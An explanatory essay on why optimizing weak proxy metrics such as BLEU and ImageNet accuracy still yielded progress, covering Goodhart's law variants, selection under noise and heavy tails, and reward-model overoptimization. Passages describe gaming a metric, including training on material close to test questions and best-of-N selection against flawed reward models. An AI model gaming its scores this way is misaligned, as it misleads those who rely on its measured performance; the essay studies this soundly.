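# Why optimizing weak metrics still produced progress in machine learning

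## What a proxy metric is and how it can fail

A proxy metric is a score that people measure and try to raise because they cannot easily measure what they want. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn a task from examples, relies on such scores. Researchers who want translations that read well and keep the meaning of the original count the words and phrases that a machine's translation shares with a professional translator's. To measure how well a program recognises what a photograph shows, they count how often its first answer matches one stored label. What people want is the goal, G, and the score is the metric, M. The difference between them, M minus G, is the discrepancy, which may be random noise or a systematic bias.

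BLEU scores translations, and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scores image classifiers. Both are weak metrics, meaning that their users knew how much they missed before anyone optimized them. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, noted that human judges weigh many subtle aspects of a translation, and offered BLEU as an inexpensive approximation of their judgment. Research groups then competed on these two metrics for years, and translation systems and image classifiers got much better.

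Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies evaluation in machine learning, lists the standard complaints about benchmarks, the contests built on these scores, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Fixed tests narrow research, invite gaming, and reward models that exploit quirks of the data. He accepts all of these complaints but writes, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

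### Benchmarks and the common task

A benchmark consists of a shared collection of examples split into a training set and a test set, a single score, and a public ranking by that score. Developers may use the training set however they like. They then run the finished system on the test set, which was held out of training, so a program that has only memorised its training examples gains nothing. The practice relies on an assumption that nobody proved in advance, that a method that does better on the benchmark will also do better on the real problems that resemble it.

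The arrangement owes much to a funding problem in the mid-1980s, when governments and companies had grown wary of artificial intelligence because it had promised more than it delivered. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes how Charles Wayne, who managed a speech recognition programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation as a solution. He enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build shared speech datasets, and he judged his programme by results on them. One of the first, TIMIT, held 6,300 utterances, ten from each of 630 speakers, and was already split into training and test sets.

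Kenneth Ward Church, a computational linguist whom Barocas and colleagues quote, called the scheme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Funders could see progress on a plot instead of having to trust a demonstration. Church also noticed that researchers who had first objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour. Wayne had introduced the score as an audit, but it became a tool for daily work, which increased the optimization pressure on it.

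Other fields of machine learning took up the pattern. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a repository of datasets online in 1987 so that researchers could compare results on the same tasks. Yann LeCun kept an informal ranking of methods for reading handwritten digits on his personal website. Netflix ran a million-dollar contest for predicting film ratings from 2006 to 2009 and received 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. It kept about three million ratings secret, using half to update a running leaderboard and the other half, on which contestants got no feedback, to choose the winner.

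Few benchmarks took that much care. Statisticians advised locking the test set away until the end, but, as Hardt points out, machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to use as often as they liked. The practice spread anyway. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best published score on a relevant benchmark as the main justification the field now accepts for a new algorithm, and uses Hardt's name for this norm, the "iron rule" of machine learning.

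### How BLEU scores a sentence

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM designed BLEU to help developers of translation systems, who constantly try out ideas and need to discard the bad ones. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and it has to be repeated for each new system. With BLEU, a professional translates the test sentences once, and after that scoring another system takes seconds.

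*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) defines its score using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the fraction of n-grams in the machine's translation that also occur in the reference, a professional's translation. A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in the reference, so a translation that consists of "the" seven times does not get full marks. Single-word matches mainly measure whether the translation has the right content, and longer matches measure whether the wording is fluent.

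Precision alone would favour very short translations, since a system could output only the few words that it was sure of. The designers therefore added a brevity penalty, BP, which Papineni likens to a cheating detector. If the translation has c words and the reference r, then BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. The full score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

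and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that the reference reads "the committee postponed the vote until next week", and that three systems offer the translations in this table.

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the panel put off the vote to the following week | 4/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 1 | 0 |
| the committee postponed the vote until last week | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 1 | 0.71 |
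| the committee postponed the vote | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The paraphrase in the top row is a good translation but scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The translation that absurdly puts the new date in the past scores 0.71. The one that omits the date has perfect precision but loses nearly half its score to the brevity penalty.

In practice BLEU is less erratic than this. Its users pool the counts over a whole test set before computing the precisions, so a zero on one sentence does not ruin a system's score. Pooling also means that the penalty for paraphrase hardly affects the ranking if all the competing systems paraphrase about equally often. But if one kind of system paraphrases more than the others, the penalty biases the ranking against it, and a larger test set will not remove that bias. Users can also supply several references for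 each sentence. In its designers' first trials, the score tracked human judgement closely.

### What top-1 accuracy counts

Top-1 accuracy is simpler. An image classifier gives each possible category a score, and its top-1 answer is the category with the highest. The metric is the share of test images on which that answer equals the stored label. (Top-5 accuracy, a more lenient relative, counts a success when the label is anywhere among the five highest.)

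A benchmark score therefore depends heavily on the categories and the labels. When researchers say "ImageNet", they usually mean the 2012 data from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that used 1,000 categories from a far larger collection. Barocas and colleagues count 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 and only three categories of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Since the test images are spread evenly over the categories, almost 12 percent of the score comes from the dog categories and only 0.3 percent from the categories of person.

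The collection's creators typed nouns into search engines and photo-sharing sites, then paid online workers to check whether each image showed the noun searched for, which became its label. A photograph of a desk with a laptop and a mug may therefore have the single label "desk", and a classifier that answers "laptop" is marked wrong.

The metric also counts all errors equally. Mistaking a Blenheim spaniel for a Welsh springer spaniel counts the same as mistaking it for a scuba diver. The score doesn't measure how confident the classifier was, whether it could handle a blurred or unusual photograph, or whether it identified the dog from the dog itself or from the grass behind it.

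### Goodhart's law

The usual reason to expect trouble from such scores comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the growth of some measure of the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

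The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) traces the first mention of Goodhart's law to a paper that Goodhart gave at its conference in Sydney in July 1975. He was thinking of the link between money and incomes when he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a humorous aside and, by his own account, based it on limited observation rather than deep analysis.

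The best-known version comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart described a tendency and tied it to attempts at control. Strathern's sentence has neither qualification, and if it is read as a universal rule, machine translation and image recognition look like counterexamples. Neither sentence gives a mechanism, so it is hard to tell in which cases a measure will fail, or how soon.

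### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes mechanisms by which a proxy metric can fail, expanding a list of four that Scott Garrabrant drew up the year before. In its set-up, a regulator, meaning anyone who makes choices by a metric, selects among possible states of the world. Each state s has a hidden true value G(s) and a score M(s) that the regulator can see. The regulator picks a threshold c and keeps only the states with M(s) ≥ c. In machine learning, the states could be competing translation systems and c the best published score.

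**Regressional Goodhart** needs nothing more than an imperfect measurement. The model is

M = G + noise

where the noise follows a normal distribution. A state with a very high M probably has a high G, and probably also a lucky draw of noise, so its true value is on average lower than its score suggests. If twenty teams submit image classifiers of equal true accuracy, one of them still comes first, and it is the one whose weak spots the test images happened to miss. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, since no inexact metric escapes it. It is also the mildest. States above the threshold still have a higher G, on average, than states below it.

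The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether this category belongs on the list, because *Goodhart's law* is about a relationship that breaks, and here the metric is as decent but imperfect after selection as it was before. The objection seems right as a reading of Goodhart, with one technical exception that the post notes, which is that the correlation between two quantities usually shrinks when one looks only at the top of the range. The category is still useful because it isolates the harm caused by noise.

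**Extremal Goodhart** happens when selection reaches states unlike those in which people first observed the link between M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the metric was always a simplification, and the part it left out was too small to notice in ordinary cases. In their machine learning example, someone fits a simple curve to data because the higher-order terms are negligible in the observed range, then uses the curve to search for high values, which leads to the region where those terms dominate. A network trained to predict human ratings of ordinary summaries can fail in the same way when a search turns up text unlike any the raters saw.

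The other route is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself differs beyond some point a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

A wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit is a physical example. For a numerical example, let a be 60, x be 0 and y be −20. A state that scores 60 is then worth 60, but a state that scores 65 is worth 45. Data from below 60 would have given no warning of this drop. In this simple model, G rises again after the drop, and a state that scores 85 is worth more than any state below the break. Even a sharp break therefore doesn't always ruin the metric permanently. Whether it does depends on how far y is below x and how far scores can rise above a.

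**Causal Goodhart** requires someone to act on the system, not just choose among its states. The regulator sees that M and G are correlated and intervenes to raise M. The effect on G depends on why the two were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant draw three diagrams, in which X is a third variable and arrows run from cause to effect.

| Case | Diagram | The regulator sets | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
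| Shared cause | G ← X → M | X | G and M may both move, but the link between them is now only leftover error |
| Intermediary | G → X → M | X | M moves, G need not, and the two become independent |
| Metric manipulation | any | M | M moves and nothing else does |

The shared-cause case is milder than the other failures. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains general test-taking skill. Marks on two tests rise together, and afterwards one mark predicts the other less well than before, but the pupils need not be worse off. More training data plausibly has a similar effect in translation, since it raises both BLEU and quality. Metric manipulation, by contrast, raises the score without improving quality. Because BLEU counts matching words, a research group can raise its score by changing how it splits text into words before scoring, without changing any translations.

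Suppose that M depends on both G and another factor X, as BLEU depends on both translation quality and whether a system happens to favor the same word choices as the reference translator. Someone who overlooks X and only selects on M has a noisier metric than they think if X behaves like noise, or an extremal problem if it doesn't. Causal Goodhart begins only when someone changes X directly, so misunderstanding what affects M is not enough to produce it.

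**Adversarial Goodhart** brings in another party, an agent with aims of its own, who acts on the proxy because the regulator uses it. Manheim and Garrabrant give a model in which this agent never touches the score. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some irrelevant factor X:

M_R = G_R + X

The agent moves first, and keeps only those states in which the product of its own goal and X is large:

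M_A = G_A × X

A product is large when both factors are strongly positive or both strongly negative, so the surviving states fall into two groups. The regulator then selects for a high M_R, which favours high X and eliminates the group with negative X. G_A is high in the remaining states, so the regulator has unknowingly done the agent's selecting.

The more familiar version works through incentives. The regulator rewards a high score, which adds M_R to the agent's existing goals, and the agent looks for the easiest way to get the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story, perhaps only a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to kill because British officials paid for dead ones. Publication, prizes and investment similarly reward model developers for high scores. A language model trained on material close to the test questions can outrank a better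 model, and Hardt compares it to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam.

Critics have called the adversarial category too broad, and it does differ in kind from the other three, which describe how a proxy diverges from a goal regardless of who is responsible. An adversary uses the same routes, by exploiting noise, seeking out extremes or manipulating the metric directly. But an adversary looks for the divergence deliberately, whereas a regulator working alone finds it only by accident.

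### Selection, direct optimization, and the size of a difference

How much damage these mechanisms do depends on whether the metric is used for selection or direct optimization. Selection means choosing among finished systems or outputs by their score, as happens in conference review and on leaderboards. Direct optimization means making the score the objective of training or search, so that a program repeatedly adjusts a system's internal settings to raise M. Selection is limited to what people have already built, and people generally build translation systems in order to translate. Direct optimization isn't limited this way, so it can produce outputs that no engineer would have thought of submitting.

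In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, selection without intervention can cause regressional and extremal failures but not causal ones. A real leaderboard selects among systems, but its competitors have seen the metric, and some tune their systems to it directly. The pressure to optimize a metric can therefore be mild across a field's papers and strong inside a single laboratory.

The size of the differences a metric has to detect also matters. A difference is coarse if it is large relative to the metric's error, and fine-grained if it is small. LeCun's February 1999 ranking of digit-reading methods contains both kinds. A plain linear classifier had an error rate of 12.0 percent, and the best version of a neural network called LeNet-5 had 0.8 percent. On the standard test set of 10,000 digits, that is 1,200 mistakes against 80, and no plausible quirk of the test would reverse the order. The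 top entry, a combination of smaller networks, had an error rate of 0.7 percent. It made ten fewer mistakes than LeNet-5, but chance in the choice of test digits alone gives each of those two counts an uncertainty of roughly nine mistakes either way.

The same metric on the same data was thus excellent for telling a linear classifier from a neural network but nearly useless for telling the two best networks apart. Competitors copy what works, so the gaps at the top of a ranking tend to narrow over time. A metric can therefore become less useful for choosing the next system even if nobody games it and its relationship to the real goal stays the same.

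## Why selecting on a noisy metric still improves the goal

Under regressional Goodhart, candidates selected using a noisy metric are worse than their scores suggest but still better on average than the rest. How much better they are depends on how closely the metric tracks the goal and how many candidates there are to choose from.

### The best of a hundred candidates

Suppose the metric is M = G + ξ, where G is a candidate's quality, ξ is the discrepancy, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The correlation ρ between M and G is 1 for a perfect metric and 0 for a useless one. A candidate that scores m standard deviations above the average has an expected quality ρ × m standard deviations above the average.

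A metric with ρ = 0.5 is poor. Since ρ² = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)), its noise has three times the variance of the quality it is supposed to measure. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected highest value among n normal draws, (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 2.50 for n = 100. If 100 teams submit systems, the winner's score is therefore about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and its quality is about 1.25 above, on average. That is half the improvement a perfect metric would give, but a system at 1.25 is still better than roughly 89 percent of the field.

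The winner's score far overstates its quality. If one point is one standard deviation of quality, then with ρ = 0.5 the metric's standard deviation is two points. The winner scores 5 points above average, of which 1.25 points are quality and 3.75 are luck. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that a share ρ² of the gain in score is real and the remaining 1 − ρ² is luck. Stricter selection increases both parts in the same proportion.

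| Candidates | Winner's score above average (points) | Winner's quality above average (points) | Quality with a perfect metric (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 1.93 | 3.86 |

Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before, so improving the metric soon helps more than adding candidates. With 100 candidates, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much, on average, as increasing the number of candidates to about 450. Any single selection can still turn out badly. When ρ is 0.5, the candidate with the best score out of 100 is worse than the average candidate on the goal about one time in twelve.

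### Why the correlation fades among the winners

If a metric's scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with quality across the whole field, the systems in the top 1 percent by score have an average quality 1.33 standard deviations above that of the field. Within that group, the correlation between score and quality as judged by people is only about 0.18. Someone who looked only at those systems might wrongly conclude that the metric had once worked but no longer did.

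| Candidates kept | Mean quality (standard deviations) | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 0.50 |
| top half | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| top 10 percent | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| top 1 percent | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| top 0.1 percent | 1.68 | 0.15 |

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. In the top 1 percent, scores have less than a third of their original spread, while the luck that separates quality from score varies almost as much as before. The correlation falls because it depends on the relative size of these two spreads. But each additional standard deviation of score still raises expected quality by half a standard deviation.

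*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when the goal and the noise are normally distributed, the correlation between metric and goal among the top fraction α of candidates goes to zero as α shrinks, but extremely slowly, roughly as one over the square root of ln(1/α). The formula is exact only in the limit, and for the present example it gives 0.25 at the top 1 percent, where the true correlation is 0.18. The paper also offers a rule of thumb that the correlation among the selected candidates holds up as long as α is larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the goal's. For ρ = 0.5 that threshold is 85 percent. Using it as a stopping rule would mean discarding only the worst 15 percent of candidates and missing nearly all of the gain in the table.

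A weakening correlation therefore doesn't prove that progress has stopped. To find out whether it has, judges would have to rate the top-scoring systems alongside older or lower-scoring ones and see whether the average rating still rises.

### Large gaps and small ones

One formula covers coarse and fine-grained differences alike. Let two systems differ in true quality by δ, and let each score carry an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two scores is then δ plus an error with standard deviation σ√2, so the probability that the better system gets the higher score is

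Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| True gap δ, in units of σ | Chance that the metric ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

The metric is barely better than a coin toss when the gap is a tenth of σ, but it is wrong about twice in a thousand comparisons when the gap is four σ.

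Comparisons are more reliable when competing systems face the same test set, as they usually do. If a test contains unusually hard photographs, every classifier loses points on them, and that part of the error cancels in the comparison. If each score has normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation r, the difference between the scores has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.75 and a true gap of half a σ, the better system scores higher 76 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent if the errors were independent. Errors that affect the systems differently, such as BLEU's bias against systems that paraphrase more, do not cancel.

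### How small steps add up

Most published improvements are small, so many of the comparisons behind them must have been little better than chance at identifying the better system. Progress can still accumulate. In a simple model, a field tries a long series of modifications to one system. Their true effects on quality average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Each measured effect is the true effect plus independent noise, and the correlation between measured and true effects is again 0.5. The field keeps every change that raises the score and drops the rest.

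A third of the changes the field keeps are harmful. Even so, after 100 proposals it has kept about 50, and true quality has risen by 20 units on average, give or take 7. A perfect metric would have raised it by 40. The chance that the field ends up worse than it started is below one in 500. That chance shrinks as the series grows, because the average gain grows in proportion to the number of proposals, while the random spread grows only with the square root of that number. The measured gains add up to 80, so the literature would report four times the progress that took place.

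A stricter standard isn't obviously better. If the field keeps only changes whose measured gain exceeds one standard deviation of such gains, the harmful share of accepted changes falls from a third to about a fifth. But the field then accepts only 16 changes in 100, and the total true gain drops from 20 to 12. The looser rule works better when proposals take little effort to produce and mistakes can be reversed.

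This argument depends on the average proposed change being about neutral. If the average change lowers quality by half a unit, accepting every measured gain brings roughly no progress, and if the average is worse than that, quality falls even as scores rise. Researchers propose changes they expect to help, so the average is probably not that bad, though the arithmetic can't establish this.

### Errors that point the same way

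Independence between errors matters even more. Fifty errors of 0.3 points add up to 15 points if they all have the same sign, but only about 2 points in either direction if their signs are random.

As with BLEU and paraphrase, the damaging kind of bias rewards or penalizes a feature that systems can have more or less of. Suppose a type of change lowers quality by 0.1 but adds 0.3 to the score for unrelated reasons. Each such change raises the score by a net 0.2, so the field accepts it. After 50 of them, the score is up by 10 and quality is down by 5. A larger test set could make this worse, because the field would accept the harmful changes more reliably.

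*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a toy world of five possible outputs, each with a known probability and true value, so the results can be calculated exactly. Someone draws n outputs, for n up to 4,096, and keeps the one with the highest score. Without selection, the average true value is about 0.31. Under one flawed metric, selection first raises it to about 0.68. The average falls towards 0.10 only with many more draws, as a rare output that the metric overrates comes to be selected almost always. Under another metric, the most overrated output is already common, and selection lowers the average true value from the start.

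Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. With Var(G) = a, Var(ξ) = b and covariance c between them, and with both still jointly normal, they find that as the threshold m rises

E[G | M > m] ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

The left side is the average value of the goal among candidates that score above m. In the running example a is 1, b is 3 and c is 0, so the formula gives a quarter of m, the same factor of ρ² as before. The result has the same sign as a + c, as does the ordinary correlation between M and G. So if the metric and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated across all candidates, selecting harder on the metric keeps improving the goal on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result in their main text for goals that vary more than the discrepancy does. A metric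 with ρ = 0.5 and independent noise doesn't meet that condition, but the version they prove in their appendix doesn't require it.

The covariance affects only how fast the goal improves, so checking the correlation once would be enough if all the variables were normally distributed. Much of the recent theory covers cases where they are not.

### What the tails decide

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. The normal distribution has a light tail. A heavy tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, the probability of an error larger than x might fall only as a power of x. Incomes and city sizes have heavy tails.

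The tails of the goal and noise distributions determine the most likely explanation for an extreme score. If goal and noise are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a candidate scores 10, an even split of 5 from quality and 5 from luck is about 70 billion times as likely as a score that is all luck, because two moderately rare events are together more likely than one extremely rare event. If the density of the noise instead falls as the fourth power of its size, the all-luck explanation is roughly 17,000 times as likely as the even split, so an extreme score is evidence of a large error.

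El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several combinations, in all but the last of which the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

| Goal | Discrepancy | What happens as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1, evenly spread | exponential | goal rises, then stays at a plateau |
| normal | normal | goal keeps rising while the correlation slowly fades |
| between 0 and 1, evenly spread | power law | goal rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
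| power law | power law with a thinner tail | metric remains an excellent guide |
| power law | power law with a thicker tail | correlation among top scorers turns negative |
| exponential, with no lower limit | power law, thicker for worse candidates | goal falls without limit |

In the plateau case, if the average discrepancy is 0.1, the goal settles at about 0.9, compared with 0.5 without selection, and further selection neither helps nor harms. In the third row, the metric's overall correlation with the goal is above 0.99, but the gain still disappears if selection goes far enough. The last row is the worst case plotted. The discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so a routine check of its size would not reveal a problem, but its extreme values are largest for the worst candidates.

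Based on the heavy-tailed cases, they warn that selecting a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the goal. For ρ = 0.9 that fraction is about 49 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The warning applies only when the discrepancy between metric and goal is heavy-tailed, so it is not a general argument against leaderboards. With normal noise, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to make the top 1 percent considerably better than average on the goal.

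In one example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. The metric underestimated how strongly the user's taste drifts, but its correlation with the user's actual satisfaction was still 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The algorithm that ranked first on the metric achieved a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. The feedback between system and user seems to have produced the heavy tail, though they don't present the simulation as evidence about real systems.

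Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions for anyone who keeps only candidates above a threshold. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal of the survivors returns to what it was without selection. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit. (They also show that the usual penalty on how far training may move a language model from its starting point does not remove the heavy-tailed problem.)

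### Four grades of Goodhart's law

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort these outcomes into four grades, according to what happens to the correlation among the selected and to the goal itself.

| Grade | As people select harder on M |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays correlated with G, and G approaches its maximum |
| Benign | the correlation fades to zero, but G still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | G stays below some level short of its maximum |
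| Strong | G falls to its minimum |

When the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, as in the worked example, the effect falls in the benign grade. Older work uses these terms differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an effect strong when the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among top scorers. By that definition, their case of a bounded goal with power-law noise is strong. By the newer definition it is only weak, because the goal ends at its average rather than its minimum.

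For the strong grade, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. If the goal averages 1 and the discrepancy's smallest value is 1, the average goal among candidates scoring above m falls as 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. Candidates that score above 100 have an average goal of one ten-thousandth at b = 3 and one millionth at b = 4. The lighter tail lowers the average goal more, the reverse of what the independent cases would suggest, because of how the discrepancy depends on the goal in this example. Tail weight alone therefore does not determine the outcome when the discrepancy and the goal are dependent.

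A simpler example shows how such a link can spoil a metric even if all the errors are normally distributed. Imagine equal numbers of good systems, with quality 1, and bad systems, with quality 0. The errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1 for good systems and 2 for bad ones. Among systems scoring above 1, 62 percent are good, so mild selection raises average quality. Above 2, the two kinds are equally common, as they were before selection. Above 4, there are 17 bad systems for every good one, so selecting this strongly gives lower average quality than not selecting at all.

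Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general result for this kind of error, in a study of choosing the highest-scoring of N outputs. If the noise is normal but its size varies with quality, the quality of the winner converges on whatever level has the largest noise, which may be below the average of random picks. For a bounded goal with independent errors they find the following:

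- with normal errors, larger N always helps;
- with Laplace errors, whose tail is exponential, the gains level off;
- with heavier tails, the goal eventually returns to its average.

The tail of the error distribution determines whether quality eventually declines as selection gets stronger, while the point where any decline begins depends on the correlation between metric and quality. In simulations with N up to 512, moderately and strongly heavy-tailed errors produced a decline at all six correlations tested. Very mildly heavy-tailed errors did not, because the decline that the theory requires begins beyond 512. In one of the simulations where noise grew as quality fell, the metric ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83 percent of the time even though selection on it was failing.

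### Measuring the tails

It takes measurement to tell which of these cases describes real metrics, and Majka and El-Mhamdi end by calling for it. Most existing measurements are of reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with both, and 16,000 texts generated by a chat model with the larger one, Starling. The score distributions looked normal or otherwise light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores and found only modest ones. But they measured the score, M, while the theorems are about the error. They argue that a light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely. They also concede that their results for selection require error and quality to be independent, which is probably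 not true in practice.

Gui and colleagues used answers that a program or an answer key could check, so they could measure the goal directly. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six failures were all in programming. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best when it chose between two answers, and its accuracy was 0.059 lower when it chose among 32. Three others did worse than a random pick even with two answers to choose from, including a Starling model that lost 0.165. The light-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues saw evidently did not guarantee good selection. Gui and colleagues also found that the spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of where selection fails. A reward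 model's accuracy at ranking ordinary pairs predicted this much better, nearly as well as their own measure of the tail.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses only the scores. For each question, it estimates how much the scores crowd towards the maximum, which is what "heavy tail" means when scores are bounded, and then chooses how strongly to favour the top answer. This method beat fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences. That is some evidence that the shape of the scores is useful, but little evidence of how often a metric fails.

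Some theoretical work is more alarming. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong grade is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because the conditions for the milder grades are narrow, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gui and colleagues' measurements don't support the claim about the default at the levels of selection they tested, since 59 of 65 combinations held up. They do support a version of the claim about the breaking point. With labelled answers, one can estimate a sensible limit on N and confirm it on fresh data, but a set of answers can't certify a metric for any N larger than the set. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result. For any fixed amount of information about the true goal, some proxy improves on the present state if the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough,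 but a sufficiently capable optimizer with the same information does worse than the present state.

Two features keep benchmark contests on the safe side of such limits. First, a score like top-1 accuracy is an average over thousands of test images, and the chance error in an average of many independent items is close to normal, even if other metrics have heavy tails. Averaging protects against extreme sampling noise but not against a shared bias. Second, research fields choose among few candidates. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 gets an extremely high score because the metric badly overrates it. A search through 100 random candidates will include such a candidate about 1 percent of the time, while a search through 100,000 will almost always include one.

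## BLEU and human judgements of translation

Machine translation has the longest record of checking a weak metric against human judgement. Since 2002, researchers have scored the same translations with both BLEU and human raters, in dozens of languages. BLEU matched human judgements well on the large differences between early systems but poorly on the small differences that most papers report.

### The first trials

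Papineni and his colleagues at IBM tested BLEU on English translations of Chinese news stories. The translations came from three commercial programs and two people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers rated the English text alone, and ten native Chinese speakers rated it as a translation of the original. Each group rated 250 translations, five versions of each of 50 sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation was 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

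Those correlations come from only five widely spaced points. The weaker human translator scored about twice as high on BLEU as the best program. A metric needs little precision to distinguish human translators from the translation programs of 2002, so the trial was good evidence that BLEU could detect coarse differences but much weaker evidence that it could rank programs of similar quality.

### Within one family of systems

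Within four years, BLEU had become the usual evidence of progress in machine translation. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) complained in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without showing a single example. They described two cases in which BLEU scores conflicted sharply with human ratings.

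The National Institute of Standards and Technology used both BLEU and human raters in its annual evaluation of machine translation. The raters scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference translation's content it preserved. In the 2005 Arabic–English round, the entry they rated highest ranked sixth of seven on BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were phrase-based statistical systems, which learn translations of short word sequences from large collections of translated text, and all six had learned from the same collection. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87 percent of the variation in adequacy and 74 percent of the variation in fluency. With the seventh entry included, the figures fell to 14 percent and 0.2 percent.

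In one sentence from that round, the reference reported that an Iranian minister "would boycott" a conference. The edited entry had "will not attend", which preserves the meaning but earns no credit. A rival system's version was so garbled that the boycott disappeared, yet it matched 27 single words to the edited entry's 24. The two raters gave the edited version 5 and 4 for adequacy and the garbled one 3 and 2.

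For the second case, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran their own experiment with Systran, a commercial program that translates using dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. They compared it with two phrase-based systems on French–English text from the European Parliament. One was trained on 14 to 15 million words in each language, and the other on one sixty-fourth of that data. They chose the second system because its BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's ratings were far better than its BLEU score would have predicted.

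A likely reason is that the statistical systems had learned from the same kind of parliamentary text that supplied the references, so their wording was closer to the references than that of Systran, which was rule-based. If so, BLEU's penalty for paraphrase mostly affected Systran.

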